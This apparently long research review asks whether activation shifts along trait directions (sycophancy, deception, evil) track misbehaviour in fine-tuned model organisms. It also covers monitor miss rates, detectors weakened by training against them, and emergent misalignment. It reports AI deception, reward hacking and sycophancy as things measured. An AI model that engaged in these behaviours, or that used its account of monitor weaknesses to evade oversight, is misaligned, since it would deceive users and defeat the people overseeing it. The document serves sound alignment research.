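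The projection onto the shortcut direction rose closely with the rate of cheating, while the projection onto the deception direction had a weaker and less consistent relationship with it. But cheating on a test is an imperfect measure of deception. The models may have exploited an easy reward without representing anyone as misled, in which case a small deception shift would be correct.

Neither study compares a dishonesty shift with the rate of lying across many model organisms. The evidence on dishonesty is therefore more limited than the evidence on malice, for which OpenAI's researchers measured both a toxic-persona feature and misalignment across many training mixtures.

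A better comparison would need a behavioural score that distinguishes lies from mistakes. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes such a score, from a test in which models act as customer-service agents. Before each conversation, the model must correctly identify what the customer is owed. It then receives a business incentive to deny the claim, but no instruction to lie. A judge records whether the model makes a false statement and whether the customer notices. The final state of the simulated system shows whether the customer gets what they are owed.

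Fine-tuning that rewarded deception made these models' lies more successful in conversations without the incentive, but it didn't make the models lie more often under the incentive. A researcher using this test to validate a deception shift would have to decide whether the shift should predict how often a model lies or how successful its lies are.

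## Does the shift track sycophancy?

There is less evidence on sycophancy than on malice or dishonesty. Su and colleagues trained models to give strongly sycophantic answers but measured activations only along the evil direction. The most direct test is a small student study at Stanford (2026), which used reinforcement learning to make a model less sycophantic. The judge's sycophancy score fell, but the model's activations moved slightly further along the sycophancy direction.

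### A lower score and a higher projection

The student gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct two-choice questions in which the user began by claiming to be pretty sure of the wrong answer. The model had to explain its reasoning briefly and then choose.

Training used 1,000 of these questions and two kinds of reward. The first gave one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. The second also subtracted a sycophancy penalty. GPT-4.1-mini rated how far the response deferred to the user's belief on a scale from 0 to 100, and the penalty was that rating divided by 100.

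The student then compared each trained model with the starting model on 200 new questions, using the same judge and the projection of their activations onto a sycophancy direction at layer 20. The direction came from five pairs of opposing system prompts. In the usual steering check, adding twice the vector to the starting model's activations raised its sycophancy score on other questions from 4 to 90, and its answers stayed coherent.

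| Reward | Change in correct answers out of 200 | Change in judge score | Change in projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | +7 | −2.97 | −0.06 |
| Correctness and judge penalty, first run | +10 | −4.43 | +0.292 |
| Correctness and judge penalty, second run | +16 | −7.48 | +0.216 |
| Correctness, judge penalty and projection penalty | +1 | −1.69 | −2.76 |

Rewarding correctness alone lowered the judge's score by 2.97 points and hardly changed the projection (−0.06, not statistically significant). With the sycophancy penalty, the judge's score fell further, by 4.43 and 7.48 points in two runs that differed only in random seed. The projection rose in both runs, by 0.292 and 0.216. It also rose at the four other layers the student checked, and it rose more in later layers.

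The rises are small, at about 0.13 and 0.10 times the standard deviation of the starting model's projections, which was 2.22. Both are statistically significant across the 200 questions, which is good evidence that these two trained models differ from the starting one. They are much weaker evidence about what this kind of training does in general, because there were only two runs, both on the same model and task.

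The training in this study also reduced sycophancy instead of instilling it. The starting model wasn't very sycophantic on the steering questions, so there may have been little sycophancy to remove. A direction that misses such a small decrease could still detect the large increase in a model organism trained to flatter.

### Two readings of the same text

The student used the split explained earlier to check whether the rise came from the text or from the new weights. Compared with the starting model reading its own answers, the projection was 0.32 higher when the starting model read the answers from the first penalised run and 0.29 higher when the trained model read them. The text part is therefore +0.32 and the processing part is −0.03, which the student considered indistinguishable from noise.

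The starting model's activations gave the same result without the new weights, which rules out one worrying explanation, that the model learned to write less sycophantic answers while its weights became more sycophantic. Grading the same text with GPT-4.1-mini and with Qwen's activations gives conflicting results, and the explanation has to lie in what the trained model wrote.

### Penalising the projection

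The student also tried putting the projection into the reward, hoping that both measures would then fall together. If $p$ is the projection of a response and $j$ is the judge's score, the reward was

$$\text{reward} = \text{correct} - \frac{j}{100} - \frac{p - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here "correct" is 1 or 0, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the starting model's projections. The projection fell by 2.76, or about 1.2 standard deviations. The judge's score fell by only 1.69 points, which wasn't statistically significant, and the model got one more question right.

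The weights in this reward help explain the result. Lowering the projection by one standard deviation earned as much reward as cutting the judge's score from 100 to 0. During training, the projection was computed from the starting model's activations. Measured the same way on the test questions, it fell by 2.01, which is worth about 0.91 points of reward. The change in the judge's score is worth 0.017 and the extra correct answer 0.005, so roughly 98% of the gain came from the projection. A smaller weight on the projection might have worked better, but the student didn't try one.

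A projection indicates sycophancy only because the two tend to vary together in ordinary answers. Training a model to lower the projection rewards any change of wording that does so, including changes unrelated to deferring to the user. The projection would probably fall whether or not the model became less sycophantic, so a low value after training is poor evidence that it did.

The same objection applies to the judge in the earlier runs. GPT-4.1-mini's score was part of the reward in those runs, so the projection was the more independent of the two measures. Researchers need a measure that wasn't used in training, such as a different judge with a different rubric, to find out whether a model has really become less sycophantic.

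About a quarter of the fall in the projection (0.75 of 2.76) came from changes in how the trained model processed a given answer. This is odd, because the reward was based on readings from the starting model, so these changes couldn't have directly increased it. They were probably a side effect of learning to write differently.

Other training methods do reward such changes directly. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways training can lower a score based on activations. It can make high-scoring answers less likely, or it can change the weights so that the same answer gets a lower score. When training could lower the score in the second way in an experiment on reward hacking (getting a high reward by cheating), the cheating stopped and the original detector became much less reliable, but a newly fitted detector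 still worked.

They saw a milder version of this with sycophancy when they penalised a model during training for relying on a sycophancy direction to prefer one answer to another. The model's sycophancy stayed close to its level before this stage of training, instead of rising as it normally would. But the original direction became slightly worse at detecting sycophancy. Its score fell from 0.981 to 0.931, where 0.5 is chance, while a new probe still detected sycophancy perfectly. After training against a direction, researchers should extract it again before they interpret a small shift.

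In an experiment in *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), penalising sycophancy more heavily only weakly changed how sycophantic the model was, and very large penalties lowered its general accuracy.

### Was the judge wrong?

The judge may have been mistaken about the student's trained model, which may have been no less sycophantic, although judges are fairly good at recognising large differences in sycophancy. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model repeatedly rewrite its answers to be more or less sycophantic, producing seven levels. A judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.887 with those levels. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) had two judge models score the same answers for sycophancy, and the scores correlated at 0.95.

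A change of 4 to 7 points out of 100 is much smaller than most of the differences in those tests. Training against a judge may also teach a model to exploit the judge's mistakes, and tests on ordinary answers wouldn't reveal this.

Under the rubric, a response that acknowledges the user's view but argues for its own conclusion should score 50, and one that disregards the view or argues directly against it should score 0. In the penalised runs, most of the fall in score came from responses that moved from the middle of the scale to below 5, while the number near 100 hardly changed. The model may have learned to stop mentioning the user's belief when it was already going to disagree, while still fully deferring to the user about as often as before.

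But the judge can't be the whole explanation, because the models' final choices also changed. There were only two options and the user always favoured the wrong one, so a wrong answer normally meant siding with the user. The penalised models gave 10 and 16 more correct answers than the starting model, so they seem to have sided with the user less often, yet their projections rose. Counting correct answers doesn't depend on a judge, but the student reports no significance test for it, so this evidence is only suggestive.

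### A direction that mixes agreement with praise

A better explanation may be that the direction represents more than the judge graded. The system prompts used to extract it called for agreement, validation, praise and flattery. The judge graded only whether the response deferred to one stated belief. If the trained model disagreed more often but in a warmer tone, the judge's score could fall while the projection rose.

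Suppose agreement and praise have perpendicular directions of length 1, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{p}$, and the sycophancy direction is $0.8\mathbf{a} + 0.6\mathbf{p}$. Training lowers the average activation by 0.5 along agreement and raises it by 1.2 along praise. The trait shift is then

$$0.8 \times (-0.5) + 0.6 \times 1.2 = +0.32$$

A judge that graded only agreement would report less sycophancy. One that graded only praise would report more.

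Agreement and praise seem to have separate directions in real models. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared agreeing with a user's false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user excessively. They used simple arithmetic and factual questions, and kept only those that the model reliably answered correctly when the user expressed no opinion. If the model then agrees with a user who says that 18 − 12 is 5, it is probably deferring to the user, because it otherwise answers 6.

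Vennemeyer and colleagues extracted separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. In Qwen3-30B, the praise direction had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with both agreement directions at every layer. The two agreement directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in the early layers, which fell to 0.6 by layer 20 and 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat. A model can therefore represent sycophantic and genuine agreement differently even when its answers look the same, but whether a direction can distinguish them depends on the layer.

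The three behaviours also responded separately to steering. Steering Qwen3-30B along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 23 times as much as the most affected of the other two, averaged over layers. The ratio was 6.8 in Llama-3.1-8B. The effects were smaller on harder questions about common misconceptions, where steering against sycophantic agreement reduced it by 4.5 percentage points and genuine agreement by 0.2.

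Vennemeyer and colleagues also explain why researchers can steer with a single sycophancy vector despite this separation. A vector extracted from mixed examples overlaps with the direction of each behaviour in the mixture, so adding it increases several of them at once. That is enough for steering, but it makes measurement ambiguous, because a shift along the vector can come from any of these behaviours.

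It is still unclear whether praise explains the student's result. When the student had a judge grade the short explanations for flattery and validation, the scores were near zero, so open flattery must have been rare. But a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation could come from a subtle change in tone, or from something else about the wording. The student could test this by projecting the same answers onto separate directions for agreement and praise.

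There may also be a technical reason. According to the study's main text, the direction was extracted from activations averaged over whole responses, but according to its appendix, only the last token was used. If the appendix is right, the direction and the readings came from different tokens, and the projection may be a poorer measure of sycophancy than the steering check suggests.

### Agreeing with the truth

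A sycophancy direction can also confuse deference with ordinary agreement. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested this by giving Llama-3-8B-Instruct both sides of 25 topics. For example, one user thinks cats are better than dogs and another thinks the opposite. A model that agrees with both is probably being sycophantic. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies. That might look sycophantic, but it mostly disagreed with the reverse, so it seems to have a stable preference for books.

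On seven topics, the model usually agreed with both sides, averaging 93% agreement. It agreed about as often (96%) with well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round. Buchan then extracted a direction from the difference between agreeing and disagreeing, and steered the model towards disagreement. Agreement fell by 89% on the sycophantic topics, but also by 14% on the true statements.

Buchan also compared the model's activations before sycophantic agreement with those before factual agreement. The two sets occupied fairly distinct subspaces, with a similarity of 0.15, compared with 0.32 when he split the same activations at random. But the steering direction overlapped almost equally with both subspaces, and the ratio of the two overlaps was between 0.90 and 0.97. The activations therefore differed between the two kinds of agreement, but the steering direction did not capture the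 difference.

If the same is true after fine-tuning, we can't tell from a shift along such a direction whether a model has become more willing to accept falsehoods or to confirm the truth. This would matter for a model organism trained on data in which users are often right.

Buchan's result is compatible with the finding that sycophantic and genuine agreement have separate directions, because the two studies compared different things. Buchan contrasted all agreement with all disagreement, so the direction was bound to reflect agreement in general. Vennemeyer and colleagues labelled the two kinds of agreement separately. The usual system prompts for sycophancy fall between these two designs. They contrast agreeing to please the user with giving an accurate answer, but if the questions are matters of opinion, there may be no accurate answer to separate deference from sincere agreement.

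This confusion doesn't explain the student's result. The penalised models sided with the user less often, so their projection onto a general agreement direction should have been lower. Something else in the text must have outweighed that effect. Buchan's study also relies mainly on one model, which he steered rather than fine-tuned.

Directions that aren't specific to sycophancy can also affect it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that vectors for particular roles, extracted without targeting sycophancy, reduced it about as well as vectors made for that purpose.

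A direction labeled "sycophancy" may represent something about the user rather than the model's behavior. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) built such a direction by comparing prompts in which the user states a wrong answer with prompts in which the user states the right one. That direction mainly reflects whether the user is mistaken, which a model can represent whether or not it then agrees.

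Pandey then trained two models to be less sycophantic. The rate of sycophantic answers fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B, but a probe trained on sycophancy prompts remained about as good at detecting false statements as before. This shows that a model's behaviour can change a great deal while the information behind a supposed sycophancy direction remains. The average projection may still have shifted, because a probe can separate two groups even after both have moved.

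### Which kind of sycophancy?

There is no single behavioral measure of sycophancy to compare an activation shift against. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three benchmarks to test three open models at successive stages of training. One measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, another how often it agrees with the user's opinions, and the third how far it validates users and avoids challenging them when they ask for advice.

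Scores on the benchmarks sometimes moved in different directions. Between supervised fine-tuning and the final version of Tülu 3 8B, the rate at which the model abandoned correct answers fell from 50.9% to 45.7%, while its agreement with opinions rose from 84.8% to 93.5% and its score for advice barely changed. A sycophancy projection could not have matched all three changes, whichever way it moved. A researcher should therefore decide which behaviour matters before extracting the direction, and check the direction against that same behaviour.

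Models may also agree for different reasons. Jain and colleagues prompted a model to agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. The activations for all three motives shared one dominant sycophancy direction, with smaller differences along others. Two model organisms could therefore shift equally along the shared direction even if one flatters its users and the other is only reluctant to contradict them. The prompts stated the motives explicitly, but the activations were still 96.7% separable when only the situation suggested them.

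The test prompts must also be able to elicit sycophancy. Llama agreed with 93% of the statements on the sycophantic topics when Buchan asked it to reply as a friend in a casual conversation, but with only 5% when he asked the same questions neutrally. The usual neutral prompts could therefore miss much of the sycophancy that training instilled.

Models suitable for a proper test may already exist. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied training on pairs of answers, which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the rejected one. They started with OLMo-3-7B after supervised fine-tuning, when it abandoned correct answers under pressure 12% of the time. They then trained 15 versions on different pairs, with one model writing all the preferred answers and another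 writing all the rejected ones.

When Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answers and the much less sycophantic Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected ones, the rate rose to 35%. Swapping the models' roles lowered it to 0.6%. Across the 15 versions, the more sycophantic the preferred model was relative to the rejected one, the more sycophantic the trained model tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

The training answers contained no obvious sycophancy. Blank and colleagues used a probe to remove up to 60,000 examples that seemed to contribute to the trait, but removing them had little effect on the trained model. Fel and colleagues had similar trouble finding sycophancy in this kind of data, and the text that most strongly activated their sycophancy direction looked much like the text that activated random ones. Projecting the training data onto a sycophancy direction is therefore unlikely to predict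 how sycophantic a model will become.

Measuring the trained models' own activations might work better. A researcher could measure the shift in all 15 versions on the same prompts and compare it with how often each version abandons a correct answer. This would test whether the shift ranks models by sycophancy, whether training instils the trait or reduces it. It would also avoid the main weakness of the student study, because neither the judge nor the projection was part of the training objective.

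## Can the shift be large without the trait?

The shift can be large even if the model doesn't have the trait. Fine-tuning moves a model's activations even when the training data are harmless, and different kinds of training move them partly in the same direction. If the trait direction overlaps with this shared direction, the activations will shift along it after almost any fine-tuning.

### Drift that different traits share

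In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each on examples of a different trait, such as self-preservation or caring about humans. They then measured how far fine-tuning had shifted each copy's average activation at layer 31 across 50 neutral prompts.

Each drift's component along a single shared axis was about 52% of the drift's length. All 276 pairs of drifts had positive cosines, from 0.09 to 0.84, and the shared axis explains much of this. If two drifts of length 1 each have a component of 0.52 along the same axis and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine is 0.52 × 0.52, or about 0.27.

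Some traits that behavioural tests had suggested were opposites, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, still produced drifts in broadly the same direction. If each drift mainly reflected its trait, the drifts of opposite traits should have negative cosines, but none did. After Hunter and colleagues removed the shared axis, the opposites were still no more opposed than random pairs (p = 0.68).

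The shared axis may be smaller in most model organisms. Qwen3-8B-Base has not been trained as a chat assistant, so all 24 datasets probably taught it to answer questions as well as to show a trait. Hunter and colleagues also compared whole drifts, and a trait direction extracted with opposing prompts might still pick out a difference that is small compared with the whole drift.

To see how shared drift enters a trait shift, write $\mathbf{m}$ for the shared axis (with length 1), $c$ for how far a model moved along it, and $\mathbf{r}$ for the rest of its drift. Then

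$$\text{trait shift} = (c\,\mathbf{m} + \mathbf{r})\cdot\mathbf{d} = c\,(\mathbf{m}\cdot\mathbf{d}) + \mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{d}$$

Suppose $c$ is 5 and $\mathbf{m}\cdot\mathbf{d}$ is 0.3. Every model then gets a shift of 1.5 from the shared drift alone. If training on evil answers adds another 0.5, the evil model has a shift of 2.0 and a harmless one has 1.5. The harmless model therefore looks three quarters as evil as the evil one.

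### One main axis in trait space

Nghiem and colleagues found a similar shared movement in chat models. They fine-tuned four starting models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets, three times each, producing 48 models. The datasets were insecure code, bad medical advice, answers that comply with harmful requests, and school mathematics. For each fine-tuned model, they analysed a profile of its shifts on seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy, power-seeking and confidence.

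In a principal component analysis, which identifies the axes along which data vary most, one axis explained 78.6% of the variance in these profiles. Along this axis, harmlessness and helpfulness fall while power-seeking and confidence rise.

Part of that 78.6% arises because the directions overlap. A drift that lowers the honesty direction, for example, tends to lower the harmlessness direction too. When Nghiem and colleagues replaced every drift with a random one of the same length, the main axis explained at most 54.5% of the variance in 95% of simulations. The real drifts are more alike than random ones, but by less than the 78.6% suggests.

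Harmless training in mathematics moved Llama and Gemma along this axis in almost the same direction as harmful training did, but less far. The distance moved is not a reliable measure of misalignment, however. Two Llama models both moved about 0.49 times the starting norm, but the one trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time, compared with 29.2% for the one trained on subtly wrong professional advice.

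Longer training makes the problem worse. Nghiem and colleagues also trained the four models for 626 steps on Alpaca, an ordinary dataset of instructions and answers. Misalignment stayed below 6% throughout, yet an alarm based only on distance along the main axis flagged about 69% of the Alpaca checkpoints as dangerous. An earlier version of the paper, which gives the shifts for each trait, reports that every model moved by about 15% of its starting norm along the helpfulness direction, averaged over checkpoints. In Mistral, at least, the movement was towards less helpfulness, although the model was learning to follow instructions.

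### Comparing the predictors

Nghiem and colleagues tested how well several measurements detect dangerous models. They used 468 checkpoints from 36 further training runs on number sequences, risky financial advice and subtle misinformation. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, which made 217 dangerous and 251 safe.

For each starting model, they fit a formula to the earlier training runs to predict the misalignment rate from the activations, then flagged every new checkpoint with a predicted rate above 6%. One formula, ridge regression, is a weighted sum, so its prediction changes linearly with each input. Another, a random forest, averages many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether honesty has fallen by more than some amount, so a forest can fit curved relationships and effects that depend on combinations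 of traits.

| Measurement | Formula | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven traits | Ridge regression | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| Evil direction | Ridge regression | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Evil direction | Random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% |
| Main axis only | Random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Overall drift size | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% |
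| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% |

In calibration, the evil direction did best with ridge regression. On the new checkpoints, this combination missed 8 dangerous ones and flagged 64 safe ones. A random forest using the seven traits missed 4 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 5 safe ones. The difference in misses could be chance, but the difference in false alarms is clear. The 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate runs from 11.8% to 42.0% for the evil direction and from 0.4% to 4.4% for the seven traits.

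The evil direction doesn't account for all these false alarms, because ridge regression on the seven traits did about as badly. The relationship between shift and misalignment may not be linear. In Nadaf's steering experiment, misalignment stayed near zero at low doses and then rose steeply. A straight line fitted to such a curve would predict too much misalignment for models with moderate shifts.

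A random forest made 53 errors on the 468 checkpoints when it used the shift along the evil direction, and 57 when it used the overall size of the drift. Drift size was slightly better for ranking dangerous checkpoints above safe ones, with a score of 0.959 against 0.932, where 0.5 is chance. On this test, then, measuring a model's movement towards evil was hardly more useful than measuring its total movement. Some of this may be noise, since the evil readings came from 20 prompts and the others from 115.

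The choice of traits matters. Nghiem and colleagues checked whether any seven directions would do as well, since seven numbers hold more information than one. Seven directions for qualities unrelated to alignment, such as formality, humour and warmth, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

But the monitor doesn't need all seven traits. With a random forest, honesty alone missed 2.8%, and honesty with corrigibility missed 1.8%, the same as the full set. Harmlessness, power-seeking and helpfulness together missed 29%, including every dangerous Llama checkpoint. The most informative traits differed between models, and a researcher can't know in advance which they will be, which is a practical reason to measure several.

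The 1.8% also depends on the examples used to calibrate the monitor. Two of the three new datasets contained harmful advice, as did the medical data used for calibration. When Nghiem and colleagues left the medical data out of calibration and tested on it instead, the forests for Qwen and Gemma missed every dangerous checkpoint, and the one for Llama missed 85%.

### Does each shift match its own trait?

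Although honesty was a successful predictor, the dangerous models may not have been especially dishonest. In the earlier version of their paper, Nghiem and colleagues compared each trait's shift with behaviour on 20 prompts designed to test that trait, across 593 checkpoints. Ignoring sign, the average correlation was 0.27 whether a shift was compared with its own trait's behaviour or with a different trait's.

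The helpfulness shift correlated more strongly with scores on the confidence prompts (0.83) than with scores on the helpfulness prompts (0.63). The harmlessness shift had almost no correlation with scores on the harmlessness prompts (0.08).

The main axis accounted for most of the correlation between these shifts and behaviour. After the researchers removed it statistically from both the shifts and the scores, the average correlation was 0.20 for matching traits and 0.28 for mismatched ones. The behavioural tests may be partly responsible, since a model that becomes generally worse will probably score worse on all of them. Still, a larger shift along the harmlessness direction in these models is evidence that something went wrong in training, but only weak evidence that the model became more harmful in particular.

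### A threshold is not a scale

The error rates in the table measure a yes-or-no decision. With 72 scoreable answers, the 6% threshold lies between four misaligned answers and five. A model that gives misaligned answers 7% of the time and one that does so 35% of the time both count as dangerous, so flagging both is scored as correct even if the monitor gives them the same prediction.

There is some evidence that the monitor does worse at higher rates. When Nghiem and colleagues set the threshold at 20% in their calibration data, the monitor missed 11 of the 13 dangerous checkpoints (84.6%). Random forests are prone to this because each prediction is an average of rates in the calibration data, so it can't exceed the highest rate there. Only 13 of the 624 calibration checkpoints were above 20%, which gives a forest little data for predicting such rates. In a later test on models trained to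 give reckless advice about extreme sports, the predictions clustered around 15% to 16%, while the true rates were 22% to 26%.

Two other results suggest that the monitor measures the degree of misalignment to some extent. Nghiem and colleagues built a separate safety score from 140 prompts, using different questions and a different judge. The monitor's predictions explained 82.7% of the variance in how far that score had fallen. Within each starting model, the rank correlation between the predictions and the fall ranged from 0.68 for Qwen to 0.87 for Llama.

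This R² is the square of an ordinary correlation, so it can be high even if the predicted rates are consistently too low. It also includes checkpoints from throughout training, so any measure that grows during harmful runs would correlate with harm.

The 36 finished models are a better test of ranking. Across them, the rank correlation between predicted and actual misalignment rates was 0.89. Twelve of the models had learned only number sequences and stayed below the threshold. If the monitor had separated those twelve perfectly from the other 24 but ordered each group at random, the correlation would have averaged about 0.67. The actual figure is higher, so the monitor probably ranked models within the groups too. However, its predictions were calibrated and used seven shifts, so one raw shift might not rank the models as well.

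### A harmless model that drifts almost as far

The twelve harmless models were easy to recognise because training on number sequences moves activations very little. It is harder to recognise a model as harmless when it is a matched benign control, meaning it was fine-tuned in the same way and on the same prompts as a harmful model, but with harmless answers.

Nghiem and colleagues made such controls for the models trained on reckless advice about extreme sports. The control drifted 72% as far as the reckless model in Llama and 65% as far in Qwen. Yet no more than 0.46% of the controls' answers were misaligned, so grading the models by drift size would overstate how misaligned the controls were.

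The control drifted 72% as far as the reckless model, but the two may have moved in different directions, so 72% isn't necessarily the share of the reckless model's drift that had nothing to do with recklessness. If the reckless model's drift has length 1, the difference between the two drifts has length 0.28 when they point the same way and √(1 + 0.72²) ≈ 1.23 when they are perpendicular. To separate the effect of the harmful answers, a researcher has to subtract the control's drift from the reckless model's as vectors, then project the result onto the trait direction.

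Write $\bar{\mathbf{h}}_c$ for the control's average activation. The adjusted shift is

$$(\bar{\mathbf{h}}_1 - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_0)\cdot\mathbf{d} - (\bar{\mathbf{h}}_c - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_0)\cdot\mathbf{d} = (\bar{\mathbf{h}}_1 - \bar{\mathbf{h}}_c)\cdot\mathbf{d}$$

The control replaces the starting model as the baseline, so any shift caused by the subject, the prompt format or the amount of training should largely cancel.

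*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) contains a behavioural example of the same correction. It compares an unmodified Qwen3.5-9B with two fine-tuned versions, one trained on data with no harmful examples and one on entirely harmful data. The original refused 87% of harmful requests, the harmlessly trained version 79% and the harmfully trained one 62%. Harmful training lowered refusals by 25 percentage points relative to the original, but by 16 relative to the harmlessly trained version. The gap between the original and the harmlessly trained version was within the noise in this small test, so the correction is uncertain.

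A control is not perfectly neutral either. Training on careful advice about extreme sports might make a model more cautious than it was before. If the reckless model has a shift of 2.0 and the control has −0.5, the adjusted shift is 2.5, and a fifth of it comes from the control's shift. Researchers should therefore report both shifts as well as the difference.

The main drawback of this control is that it requires a second fine-tuned model for every organism and a set of harmless answers to the same prompts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar et al., 2026) is a behavioural study of this kind, with eight open models and 13 harmful datasets. Twelve of the datasets had a control with the same prompts, so the controls could require up to 96 extra models.

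Almost all of Domingues and colleagues' controls showed close to no misalignment. The exception was Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code, which scored 0.275 on their overall measure. Secure code was also the only control that didn't reuse the prompts of its harmful counterpart. One case can't prove that the different prompts caused this, but it is a reason to match the prompts exactly.

### Subtracting the average drift

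A researcher who already has many organisms can average their drifts and subtract the average from each one instead of training controls. This is close to what Hunter and colleagues did when they removed the shared axis. The method takes almost no compute, but the organisms must come from the same starting model and have varied traits. If all of them are malicious in different ways, the average drift will include malice, and subtracting that average will remove much of what the researcher wanted to measure.

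Shared drift can also include real changes in behaviour. In their main experiments, Hunter and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on data designed to elicit no particular trait. Afterwards, the model refused somewhat fewer harmful requests and showed less care for the user. On average, training on specific traits had larger versions of the same side effects.

Training the chat model on one trait also changed its other traits, and these side effects made it more like its base model. Across 24 traits, the average change in a trait from training on other traits had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the difference in that trait between the base model and the chat model. Fine-tuning on almost anything may partly undo the training that gave the chat model its character.

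A model fine-tuned on harmless data may shift moderately along a harmfulness direction because it really has become a little more harmful. Subtracting the average drift across fine-tuned models would hide this. The adjusted shift compares the model's level of the trait with that of other fine-tuned models, while the ordinary shift compares it with that of the starting model. Someone choosing model organisms for an experiment probably wants the adjusted shift, but deciding whether a model is safe to release also requires the ordinary one.

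### The cost of reading several traits together

Measuring seven traits instead of one takes little extra computing, since the same activations can be used for all of them. Most of the work is in calibration. For each starting model, Nghiem and colleagues trained 12 models and graded 72 answers from each of 156 checkpoints, over 11,000 answers in all.

Some of those checkpoints also have to be dangerous. In one test, the researchers removed all the harmful advice from the calibration data and tested whether the monitor could detect models trained on such advice. It missed only 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed the data on extreme sports, it missed 68.0%. This left three dangerous checkpoints in the calibration data for Llama and none for Qwen or Gemma, and the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint it was tested on for all three models. Mistral still had 65 dangerous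 checkpoints in its calibration data, and its monitor missed only 1.9%.

The calibration may not carry over to a new model. A random forest calibrated on the four smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint in Qwen 2.5 14B. In Phi-4 14B it missed none and flagged 7.4% of the safe ones as dangerous. When calibrated on Qwen 2.5 14B itself, it missed 16.4% of that model's dangerous checkpoints. All of these models were fine-tuned with LoRA, so the calibration may not carry over to full fine-tuning either.

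Even rewording the extraction prompts can upset the calibration. With paraphrased prompts, the monitor ranked checkpoints almost as well as before, but at the same 6% threshold it missed 8.8% of the dangerous ones instead of 1.8%. Choosing a new threshold reduced the miss rate to 4.6%. A researcher would have to recalibrate to read the prediction as a misalignment rate, but not to rank organisms.

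Calibrating to a single misalignment rate also loses information about the kind of misalignment. Domingues and colleagues scored models separately on eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and toxic content, and found that models with similar overall rates could have very different scores on individual behaviours. A monitor fitted to the overall rate would correctly give two such models the same prediction, even if one mostly deceived its users and the other mostly abused them. To measure particular traits, a researcher would have to score the calibration models' behaviour on a separate test for each trait and calibrate against those scores.

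### Models that start out misaligned

None of these corrections helps if the starting model already has the trait. The shift measures change from the starting model, so a model that begins malicious and stays equally malicious has a shift of zero.

In the earlier version of their paper, Nghiem and colleagues tested their monitor on further training of a model that was already misaligned. This was a Mistral model they had trained on insecure code, with a misalignment rate of about 7%. With the danger threshold at 5%, the original monitor missed 44% of dangerous cases. After they recalibrated the monitor on this model, it missed none but flagged every safe case, probably because the starting point was already above the threshold and the monitor had learned to associate even small drifts with danger.

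Nghiem and colleagues then raised the threshold used both to trigger the alarm and to define a case as dangerous. At 19%, the recalibrated monitor missed 10% of dangerous cases and flagged 15% of safe ones. At 30%, it missed every dangerous case because its predictions never reached that level.

They recommend testing the starting model's behaviour before relying on the monitor, which takes only one behavioural evaluation. If an organism was trained in several stages, a researcher can also measure the shift from the model before the first stage. If that model is no longer available, the shift covers only the later stages, and the researcher has to measure the earlier changes another way.

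## Does the training method change what the number means?

The training method changes what the number means, at least sometimes. Someone making a model organism can update all the weights or train only a small LoRA adapter, and this choice can affect how misaligned the model becomes, how far its activations move, and whether a monitor calibrated on one method works on the other. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported broad misalignment both after full fine-tuning and with a single rank-1 adapter. But the two studies that compare the methods most closely seem to disagree about whether both methods move a model in the same direction.

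### Higher rank, smaller shift

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with LoRA at several ranks and with full fine-tuning. For each model, they counted misaligned answers to unrelated questions and calculated the cosine between the model's activation drift and a misalignment direction.

| Training | Cosine of drift with misalignment direction | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
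| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | 0.3% |

Within this series, the activation shift follows behaviour. The four models fall in the same order on both, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 24. However, each rank had only one training run, and any other quantity that changes steadily with rank would match the behaviour equally well. For example, the share of coherent answers rose from 79% at rank 1 to 93% at rank 64.

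Misalignment also doesn't fall in proportion to the cosine. Between ranks 1 and 32, the cosine falls by 0.06 and misalignment by 5.3 percentage points. Between rank 64 and full fine-tuning, the cosine falls by 0.15, but misalignment falls by only 1 point because it was already close to zero.

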